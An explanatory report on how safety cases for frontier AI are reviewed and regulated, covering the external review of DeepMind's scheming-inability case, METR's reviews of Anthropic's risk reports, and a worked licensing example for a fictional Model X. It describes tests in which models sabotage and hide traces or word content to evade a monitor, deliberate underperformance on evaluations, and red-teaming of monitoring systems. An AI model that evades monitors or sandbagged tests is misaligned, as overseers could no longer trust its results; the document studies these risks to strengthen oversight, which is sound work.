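| The model gains access to a stranger's computer | Top claim | Restrict the model at once and investigate |

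If the developer has linked each piece of evidence to the claims it supports, software can mark every claim that a change affects. But Gohar and colleagues note that existing continuous monitoring systems need people to specify the triggers in advance and can't deal with changes in the wider context. Small warnings are also easy to ignore one at a time. Nimrod aircraft had leaked fuel since the 1970s, and Haddon-Cave found that people had come to see the leaks as normal. A developer could set a limit in advance, such as three near misses in a month, so that nobody has to decide each time whether another one matters.

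The expiry date should depend on how fast the relevant conditions change. A year may be reasonable for a pump whose design is fixed, but it looks long for Model X, since new attack methods and much better tools can appear within a few months. The developer would have to show that the model's safety margin is large enough to last until the expiry date, as Buhl and colleagues require in their sketch of a case with a buffer. A shorter period means more frequent reviews, and if these become routine, staff may copy the old text and change only the date.

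An expiry date also needs a consequence if nobody renews the case in time. The developer could take Model X offline or remove its riskiest tools until the review is finished. This is possible only while the model runs on computers that the developer controls. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall them or stop people from using the model after its safety case expires. Before publishing the weights, the developer would need an argument that holds for as long as people might use the model and covers tools and attacks that don't exist yet.

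## How outside reviewers have checked real safety cases

The standard for Goal Structuring Notation, the most widely used way to draw a safety case, divides a review into four steps. The safety engineer Tim Kelly proposed them in 2007, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, a study of whether language models can help with such reviews. For the Model X case, the steps would look like this:

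1. Understand the argument. The reviewer finds the top claim, the evidence and every step between them, including the step from 300 practice tasks to real attacks.
2. Check its form. The reviewer looks for structural errors, such as a claim with nothing under it or a claim that supports itself.
3. Check that the developer has expressed it fully. If the developer never says what makes a cyberattack "serious", nobody can judge the top claim.
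4. Try to defeat it. The reviewer looks for reasons why a premise might be false, such as the lack of tasks that involve deceiving an employee.

Reviewers may run out of time before the fourth step. Yu and colleagues note that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers then have to find the argument in the text, which safety engineers call "industrial archaeology", and some end up commenting on the presentation instead of the reasoning. Writers make this worse when they assume that the reviewer knows the system as well as they do.

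In Kelly's process, the developer first reviews its own case, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. Frontier AI has no such authority, so outside reviews have come from researchers who picked a published case and from evaluators given access by a developer.

### DeepMind's argument

Google DeepMind published its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. The case's top claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind therefore didn't have to prove that the model's goals were good, which is harder.

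The argument is about two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act against the developer's wishes without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the skill to use that knowledge. DeepMind's argument had two premises:

- To cause severe harm in this deployment, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
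- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the first by comparing AI systems with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It also cited expert consensus that a model would need situational awareness. DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. It expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for up to four months.

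### The team and its method

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, has seven authors, including Stephen Barrett, who led the work, and Robin Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0. Six people did the review, each working about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team relied on published documents.

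Each member first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid being swayed by the group. The team then examined the purpose and scope of the case, checked the form of the argument, drew a model of the system and brainstormed ways it could cause harm. Two members each took one branch of the argument, listed defeaters for every step and criticised each other's lists. Team members also searched for counterexamples, read the papers DeepMind cited and graded the test evidence. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases. Throughout, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends to counter the confirmation bias of a safety case's writers.

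Many of the faults were apparent from the first reading, once the reviewers had pooled their notes. Those with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more faults. The reviewers write that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent part of the three months working out things that they thought DeepMind should have supplied.

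### What the reviewers found missing

One missing item was a definition of "severe harm". In a separate paper, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers based their own definition on New York's RAISE Act and British government guidance about security risks. A developer can reasonably want society to choose the threshold, but it still has to tell readers which one it used.

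The top claim was also broader than the argument for it. The text of DeepMind's paper was mostly about harm through scheming, and its abstract called the model "almost certainly incapable" of that. But the argument's diagram used the words "could not" and covered any severe harm from a misaligned model. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broader wording on purpose because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

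DeepMind had not published a model of the system, so the reviewers drew one with eleven components, including the people who assign and approve work, the software that assembles prompts, the model's memory, its tools, the access controls, the monitors and the language model. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The other components can make up for abilities the language model lacks. For example, a model with little situational awareness could learn about its surroundings from its prompt or from notes saved in earlier sessions. It could also carry out a harmful plan as a series of file reads and small configuration changes that each look innocent, which takes less skill at concealment than a single obviously harmful act.

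Some of the reviewers' scenarios require neither ability. In one, an engineer gives a coding assistant too much access to a system close to live services. The assistant changes the settings, the automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without noticing the danger. Under normal traffic, the new settings cause Google Cloud to fail, and payment systems, airlines and hospitals go down with it. This could happen even if all of DeepMind's test results were right. The reviewers rated such scenarios as moderately plausible unless there are additional safeguards, but they had few details of the safeguards Google uses.

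The reviewers also pointed out that the safety case could soon become invalid. It depended on the model lacking certain abilities, but DeepMind was working to increase some of them, because situational awareness, planning and an understanding of other people's beliefs make an AI product more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say which behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

### The premise about human oversight

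DeepMind's first premise depended on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison to employees.

They then looked for counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change reached a critical system and the ordinary controls failed to stop it, even though nobody had used exceptional stealth.

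The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. A saboteur could submit the same faulty update as CrowdStrike's and call it a mistake, which answers the possible objection that both incidents were accidents while DeepMind's argument was about deliberate sabotage. One such case refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight "cannot" cause severe harm. It doesn't show how often oversight fails, so DeepMind could still defend a narrower claim about particular controls if it described them and showed that they work.

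The expert consensus on situational awareness was also weaker than DeepMind suggested. DeepMind cited two papers, neither of which establishes that "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm. One describes how a model could deceive its developers by reasoning about its training, which supports the idea that scheming takes some situational awareness. The other also discusses failures that require none, such as a model that learns the wrong goal in training.

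### How the reviewers graded the tests

The reviewers used verbal grades of confirmation instead of likelihood ratios. They graded separately whether the tasks measured the right ability, whether Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on them, and whether it therefore lacked the ability in real use:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a good measure of the ability | Moderate | Weak |
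| Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability that matters in real use | Weak | Weak |

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the support. In one, the model had to spot an opportunity for sabotage, take it and remove the traces. In the other, it had to word forbidden content so that a monitoring system would miss it. A very stealthy model should have done much better on both than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

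The other three tests were less informative. A model could fail a long test of strategic rule-breaking because it was bad at planning. Results on the remaining two, which covered patterns of oversight and sabotaging a person's decisions, could reflect persuasiveness, speed or a user's haste as much as stealth. In the decision test, models swayed people without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. In the first counter-case, both the oversight and decision tests count as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

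The reviewers counted the eleven tests of situational awareness as about three distinct tests. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish its task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. A model might understand its situation and still fail because it gave up too early or used its tools badly. Most of the tests also ran in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over weeks of use.

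The reviewers thought that a model with dangerous abilities in real use might also have failed many of these tests, so the weak grades don't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro did well.

### Three counter-cases

A counter-case is a reviewer's structured argument that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to show that the system will cause harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* summarises three counter-cases.

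The first counter-case is that the tests cannot show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the two abilities. It combines six arguments:

- The model may have underperformed on purpose.
- The tests of situational awareness are too narrow.
- Most of the stealth tests say little about stealth.
- Black-box testing cannot provide enough assurance when the possible harm is this severe.
- The tests record what a model does, so they can't distinguish a model that is unaware of its situation from one that chooses not to act on what it knows.
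- DeepMind never argued that behavioural tests alone are a sufficient kind of evidence.

The reviewers write that any one of these arguments is enough if it is strong. One strong argument would defeat the claim that the model lacks both abilities, but DeepMind needed it to lack only one. If the stealth tests had been convincing, the narrowness of the situational awareness tests would not have mattered. The argument about deliberate underperformance is more damaging because it applies to both sets of tests, and DeepMind had itself listed this as a limitation. But the reviewers ask for proof that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming, which nobody can currently give. It would be more realistic to ask for a check with a known error rate.

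The second counter-case is about oversight. DeepMind did not say who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut the model down. AI systems can work faster than employees and produce more than people can read, and every copy of a model may share the same fault. Reviewers get tired of alarms and come to trust a system that has worked well for months. A company also saves money by checking less. If AI helps write the monitoring software, a misaligned model could weaken the checks on its successors.

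In the third counter-case, the reviewers object that DeepMind gave evidence only about the product, whereas aviation, nuclear power and medicine also require evidence about the organisation behind it. A test result may not apply after an update unless the company controls changes to the model. Somebody also has to verify the test software, especially if the model can alter it. The company needs people with the authority to stop a release despite commercial pressure, and staff competent to judge the evidence. The reviewers note that DeepMind itself said its human comparison scores needed "a pinch of salt" and its pass marks were "somewhat arbitrary". They argue that checks on staff competence should catch such weaknesses before anyone relies on the results.

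Better tests would partly answer the first counter-case but would not address the third. The Model X case has the same gap, since it contains no claim about who at the company could block the release.

### How fair the review was

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a release decision, although DeepMind may have meant it as research. The published record is ambiguous. The document that accompanied Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case and says that an experimental version had not reached the alert threshold, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the case was research, DeepMind had less reason to publish a hazard log, a numerical risk target or an account of its safety culture. The reviewers' objections to the premise about oversight and to the tests apply either way.

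According to the review, DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 weaknesses, or "defeaters", that the reviewers found when checking the logic of the argument. The ten include the possibilities that AI gets weaker oversight than employees and that a model acts too fast for people to stop it. The reviewers object that DeepMind still concluded that the case would hold in the near future, without estimating these risks or explaining why they were acceptable.

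The grades are the judgements of two members of the team, and no second group graded the same evidence independently. Some of the faults the reviewers found are departures from Claims, Arguments, Evidence, a notation that Bloomfield also helped to develop. For example, its guidance discourages arguments that depend on one of two claims being true. DeepMind's premise that the model lacks "at least one" of two abilities is logically sound, but arguing that it lacks both would be safer, because the case would still hold if it were wrong about one of them.

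The reviewers call DeepMind's argument clear and its tests thoughtful, and they praise the decision to publish the tests. They consider the case unusually explicit for a public justification of a frontier model release, and they think its gaps reflect the state of the field. They also worry that published criticism could discourage other developers from sharing their cases. The review does not include any comments from DeepMind on the draft.

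At the end, the team reread its first notes and found doubts it had not pursued. One was whether DeepMind had made an inability argument at all. If a model needs exceptional stealth only because people are monitoring it, the argument relies partly on control, and a control argument requires evidence that the monitoring works.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, has worked with much more inside information. Since October 2025 it has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company describes the risks of its models and explains why it considers them acceptable.

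Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the first in the series, that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They described the report as practice for possible future duties under the company's safety policy, so its purpose was clearer than that of DeepMind's case. Two people reviewed it internally. Anthropic also shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material with METR for an outside review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

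In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places. METR again saw an unredacted version and summarised what the company had redacted from the public one. It also reviewed two successive versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the second.

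METR was more critical in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." As with a counter-case, a reviewer can reach this verdict without believing that the risk is high. METR published an original and an updated review, and METR (2026) again expected Anthropic to change the public report. DeepMind's reviewers had wanted this kind of back-and-forth with the developer but completed only one round.

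Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. The first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, resembles DeepMind's second premise. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, that safeguards would probably limit the damage, and that the company's search for threats was sufficient. These additional claims give the argument more support if the models turn out to be stealthier than Anthropic believes, but they also give a reviewer more to check, including the company's monitoring, security and training methods.

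In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review of this argument as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, none of which affected their conclusions. A veto still weakens a series of reviews, because readers can't tell whether the company has suppressed others. The reviewers expected different terms for future work.

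### The November 2026 assessment

On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. One was its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

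METR read both the private and public versions of the August report, which gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR itself calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and numbers in the private version.

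METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the company's central estimate of 1.97. But that estimate is only 1.5% below 2, far less than the uncertainty in such an estimate, and readers of the public version could not tell how close it was.

The other document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal material from 12 August to 29 October for this assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of this material, which includes training metrics, computing power, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

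Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators would not have been surprised by a factor of about 1.3 or 3. Brinsa reports that, in METR's main analysis, scores on an index of many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

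METR considered Anthropic's informal polls of its staff very loose evidence. Staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but faster individual work doesn't speed up a company's progress by the same amount. An experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for computing power.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check how METR judged whether the acceleration might soon slow down. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator with the same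 files might therefore have reached a different estimate.

METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

Reports of the result left out much of its uncertainty. The summary of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3.

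### What each kind of access let reviewers check

Reviewers can also test a developer's safeguards directly. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. DeepMind's reviewers also had doubts about oversight, but without access to the systems, they could only argue that DeepMind had not shown the systems would work.

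| Review | What the reviewers had | What they could check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's scheming case, April 2026 | Published documents and a clarification of the top claim | The logic, the premises, the scope and the choice of tests | How oversight works in practice, and whether the case informed a release |
| Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | Three weeks with some of the systems | Whether an attacker could get past those systems | The systems outside the exercise |
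| Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | The internal report | The reasoning in the unpublished version | The records behind the report |
| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | The private report, internal data and interviews | Whether the public wording matched the private estimates, and whether the data supported them | The behaviour of unreleased models |

The CrowdStrike example used public facts, so more access would not have made it stronger. The reviewers only had to check whether DeepMind's premise was consistent with those facts. Readers can repeat the reasoning and find its weak points, such as the size of Knight Capital's loss. But no outsider could have learned from Anthropic's public report that its private estimate was so close to 2.

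Inside access also gives the developer some power over the review. Anthropic decided which requests to grant and which evidence METR could publish. The team that examined DeepMind's case needed no permission to publish its criticism, but it could not make DeepMind supply the missing information.

The same trade-off would apply to Model X. A reviewer who read only the published case could notice that none of the 300 tasks involves deceiving an employee, and anyone could confirm this from the task list. A reviewer would need the logs to find the 48 crashed attempts, and might need the developer's consent to share those logs.

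## How regulators could decide whether a safety case is valid

METR and the team that examined DeepMind's case could publish criticism but not stop a release. A regulator with legal powers could stop one, but to use those powers fairly, it would have to tell developers in advance what to submit, how good the evidence must be and what happens if the evidence falls short.

### What laws and codes require in late 2026

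The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply. A statement by its drafters, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, calls it a voluntary tool. The European Commission says most relevant providers have signed it. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act.

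Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must send a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how the company decided to go ahead. These elements make up most of a safety case. The developer must also define measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for later improvements, tests that fail to elicit the model's full capabilities, and safeguards that attackers get around. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer may not proceed.

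The Code sets a qualitative standard for tests, which must be at least "state of the art" and suit the model and the risk. METR's (2025) sample framework for companies that follow the Code lists internal validity, external validity and reproducibility as scientific standards. A result has internal validity if it is correct for the conditions of the test, and external validity if it also holds in real use. In the Model X case, crashed attempts threaten internal validity, and the difference between practice systems and a real hospital network threatens external validity.

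Developers also have to report how they scored each test and drew out the model's abilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. In the Model X test, 48 of the 1,500 attempts crashed, so five random samples would have only about a 15% chance of including a crashed one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 150 the chance would be over 99%.

Under the Code, the developer sets its own capability levels, acceptance criteria and safety margin, and may describe a risk simply as "moderate". The AI Office then has to judge whether those choices were "appropriate".

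Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and require corrective measures. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedural rules, says officials may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights. They may also make the provider switch off any logging that would record their tests.

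A provider doesn't need approval before it releases a model. But in urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

Two American states, including California, rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. It can punish a developer for a missing or dishonest report, but the law doesn't let officials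 reject an honest report on the grounds that the tests were weak.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this ban with duties similar to California's.

| Law or code | Does it require a safety case? | Does it set a quality bar? | Can an official reject the evidence? |
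|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Most of one, as a Model Report, if the provider follows the Code | Yes, in words; the provider sets the numbers | Yes, by finding a breach of the Act, usually after release |
| California's SB 53 | No, only a framework and summaries of assessments | No; the developer describes its own methods | Only for missing or false statements, or failure to follow the framework |
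| New York's RAISE Act | No, duties similar to California's | No | Much as in California |

### Regulators that already judge safety cases

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes its Safety Assessment Principles and the more detailed guides its inspectors use. Under the principles, a safety case should be accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its purpose. Inspectors examine a sample of the case, chosen for its importance to safety.

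The nuclear principles also set a limit of one in 10,000 per year, and a target of one in a million per year, for the risk that accidents at a site will kill any particular person outside it. A new plant should at least stay within the limit. Once it meets the target, inspectors need not press for more, although the operator still has a legal duty to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI regulator couldn't copy these figures, since nobody can yet estimate the yearly risk from a frontier model so precisely. It could still set a limit and a target for evidence by publishing one level below which it always rejects a safety case and a higher one above which it stops asking questions.

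"As low as reasonably practicable" means that a company may stop adding protection when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle could help with extreme AI risks. If severity is treated as infinite, even a negligible chance of human extinction makes the risk infinite. No cost would then be disproportionate, and the principle would forbid every release. Before applying the principle, the regulator would have to set a limit on the probability of such a disaster or put a finite value on the harm.

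The Building Safety Regulator judges safety cases for occupied high-rise housing in England. The people responsible for a building must show that they have assessed the dangers of fire spread and structural failure and taken all reasonable steps to control them. The regulator also looks at how they report serious incidents and involve residents. Because the law names the dangers, an official can quickly see whether a case has left one out. The EU Code similarly requires signatories to address four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. "All reasonable steps" is harder to apply to AI because AI developers don't have the decades of accepted practice that fire engineers can point to.

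A third approach is type approval, in which an assessor examines a sample of a product before the manufacturer sells copies of it. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, describe how this will work for AI safety components in industrial machines, such as a system that detects people near a robot. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require a "notified body", an independent assessor designated by a national authority, to examine a sample design, each unit or the manufacturer's quality system. The AI Act also gives this body access to the data and the model. The Act's rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start only on 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

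Neither law requires a safety case, but Locherer and colleagues argue that a good one would make approval possible. The assessor should be able to examine each claim and piece of evidence separately, find the gaps easily and conclude that the risk is tolerable without testing the whole system. This requires claims precise enough to measure. For example, the manufacturer could declare in advance that failing to detect a person five times in a row would invalidate part of the case and trigger an investigation.

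They also warn against fixed test catalogues. If the official test for a sensor is to detect a black cylinder, a developer can train the AI on black cylinders and pass without making it better at detecting people. They suggest that the certification authority create representative test data that the developer has never seen. This approach would also suit frontier AI, where published tasks can end up in training data. The EU's power to switch off a provider's logging would help keep such tests secret.

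### The Validity Case

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a "Validity Case" for AI systems that make claims about people. Its example is an employer whose model predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. Managers want to automatically reject applicants with low scores, which they treat as a sign of poor diligence. They are claiming that the forecast is accurate, that the score measures diligence, and that automatic rejection improves recruitment. Evidence for the first claim gives little support to the others, since people also leave because of bad working conditions. The forecast may also fail for applicants unlike those the employer hired, because it has data only on the people it hired.

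The institution has to state each claim and its evidence, explain what could undermine it and say who can suspend the system. An assessor then makes one of four findings, which also suit a frontier safety case:

| Finding | Required response | Example from Model X |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning or measure | Rewrite or withdraw it | The developer never defined a "serious" cyberattack |
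| The claim makes sense but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on it | No task involves deceiving an employee |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, and monitor it | The model is safe enough for three months behind a guard program |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or a key assumption fails | Suspend the use affected and review earlier decisions | After release, the model solves one of the 300 tasks |

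The assessor must not average the evidence into a single score, because strong evidence on one question could hide a serious gap on another. There is no universal pass mark, so the assessor has to justify the standard of evidence by how serious a mistake would be, who it would harm, whether it could be reversed and what the alternatives are.

Mukundan and colleagues also show why more data may not help. Let *o* be everything the testers observed and *z* a hidden fact about the system. Any theory that assigns probabilities *q*(*z* | *o*) to the hidden fact gives the combined distribution

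*p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*).

Every choice of *q* gives the same *p*(*o*) when summed over *z*, so all these theories fit the observations equally well. Only a justified assumption or a new kind of evidence can distinguish between them. For Model X, the hidden fact could be whether the model is unable or unwilling to solve the tasks. A score of zero fits both explanations, and another 1,500 attempts of the same kind would not show which is correct. Where several explanations remain, Mukundan and colleagues ask whether the same action would be justified under each.

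The proposal explains what should follow from weak evidence more clearly than how to recognise it, so two assessors could still disagree on whether evidence is "insufficient". Mukundan and colleagues say that the proposal's effectiveness needs testing, including whether assessors reach consistent decisions, and that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. Even so, the four findings would improve on current practice, in which a critical review leads to no particular consequence.

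### A decision procedure, applied to Model X

These laws, criteria and proposals suggest a six-step procedure in which a regulator defines the decision to be made, sets the standard of evidence, returns incomplete applications, tests the weakest claims, checks selected evidence and gives a verdict. Suppose a government gives a regulator the power to license frontier models, and the developer of Model X applies for a license. The application and its results are fictional.

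The regulator first writes down the question it must answer: may the developer offer this exact version of Model X, with the listed tools, to customers over the internet for one year? A hash identifies the version. Use by the company's own staff and publishing the weights are separate decisions, because different people would have access and different safeguards would apply.

Next, the regulator sets the standard of evidence, before anyone looks at the results. The EU Code says scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. If the worst a model could do was deface a website, the regulator might accept the developer's own tests and check a few logs. An attack that shuts down a hospital could kill people, so the regulator puts Model X in its strictest class. This class requires new tests by outsiders, a sandbagging check with a known error rate, and at least one protection that works regardless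 of how the model behaves in tests.

An official then checks that the application is complete. This step needs little technical judgement and could save months. DeepMind's reviewers, who spent about four person-months on their review, wished they could have sent the case back early. The first Model X application fails this check because it doesn't define "serious", name anyone who could block the release, include easier tasks, or check for sandbagging. The regulator returns it with a list of omissions, and the developer may apply again. Returning the application isn't a finding that the model is dangerous.

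In its second application, the developer defines a serious attack as one that could kill someone or cause at least $10 million in damage. It reports that a check found no sandbagging, although the method misses one in five models that deliberately underperform. Model X solved most of a new set of beginner tasks, a few intermediate ones and still none of the original 300. These results show that the test software can register a success. They also show that the safety margin is thin, since a year of better prompts and tools might raise intermediate skill to a dangerous level.

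The regulator's experts first examine the claim most likely to fail, that any dangerous model could solve at least one of the 300 tasks. The developer has already excluded attacks that involve deceiving a person. One expert points out that criminals trade passwords stolen in earlier breaches, so a model could buy one and log in without deceiving anybody or finding a software weakness. None of the tasks covers this. A single counterexample defeats the claim, however carefully the developer ran its tests, so the regulator doesn't need to check the logs yet.

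The developer responds by adding a guard that blocks connections to any computer the customer hasn't proved it owns. The safety case no longer relies only on the AI system's inability to cause harm, so the regulator now also needs evidence that the guard works.

The regulator checks the evidence in detail only after this. It reads 150 randomly chosen attempt logs, which takes about 25 hours at ten minutes each. Its staff get access to the model, with the provider's logging switched off, and run 60 new tasks written to look like ordinary customer work. Model X solves none of the hard ones. A hired team attacks the guard and gets around it once by disguising the target's address. The developer fixes the fault, and the team's second attempt fails. Rerunning all 300 original tasks would cost more and reveal less, because it would miss whatever they missed the first time.

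The regulator still can't be sure whether Model X is unable or unwilling to attack, so it asks whether the same decision would be right in either case. If the guard would stop even a capable model, the answer is yes, and the regulator grants a licence. The licence lasts three months because the margin is thin. The developer must keep the guard on, retest the model every month and report every attempt that the guard blocks. If Model X solves one of the hard tasks, the licence is suspended automatically.

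If the developer had applied to publish the weights, the regulator should have refused, because publication would let anyone run the model without the guard. The safety case would then depend again on a claim that has already failed. Unconditional acceptance would make sense only if the model were far below the dangerous level and outsiders had confirmed the evidence.

The developer should be able to reply to a refusal, just as AI providers can before the EU fines them. The regulator also needs to be able to change its mind. Under EU rules, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the case relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's risks have changed significantly.

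No regulator has used this procedure on a frontier model. Its weakest point is the second step, because how strict each class should be depends on how much risk a society will accept in return for a useful product, and engineers can't decide that. Strict standards will also delay some harmless models, so hospitals that could have used Model X to find their own security holes would have to wait. But a regulator that publishes its standards before companies apply makes this trade-off openly, before a company is pressing it for approval.

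### Audit levels and accredited reviewers

Brundage and his co-authors propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a short audit with limited access, and the highest is continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The level describes how far a reader can rely on the audit, not whether the audit found the system safe.

Audit levels fill a gap in the procedure because a regulator could set a minimum level for each class of risk. For Model X, it might refuse to consider an audit in which the developer decided what the auditor could see. However, customers may mistake "level 3" for a safety grade. A thorough audit can still rely on bad tests, so the regulator would still need to check that the method fits the claim.

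A regulator could accredit outside organisations to review safety cases. In the EU machinery system, a national authority has to assess and designate an organisation before it can act as a notified body. A similar system for frontier AI would give the regulator more reviewers to draw on, and developers would know whose reviews it accepts. But companies that choose and pay their own reviewer will be tempted to look for a lenient one. The regulator could assign the reviewer instead and charge the developer a fee.

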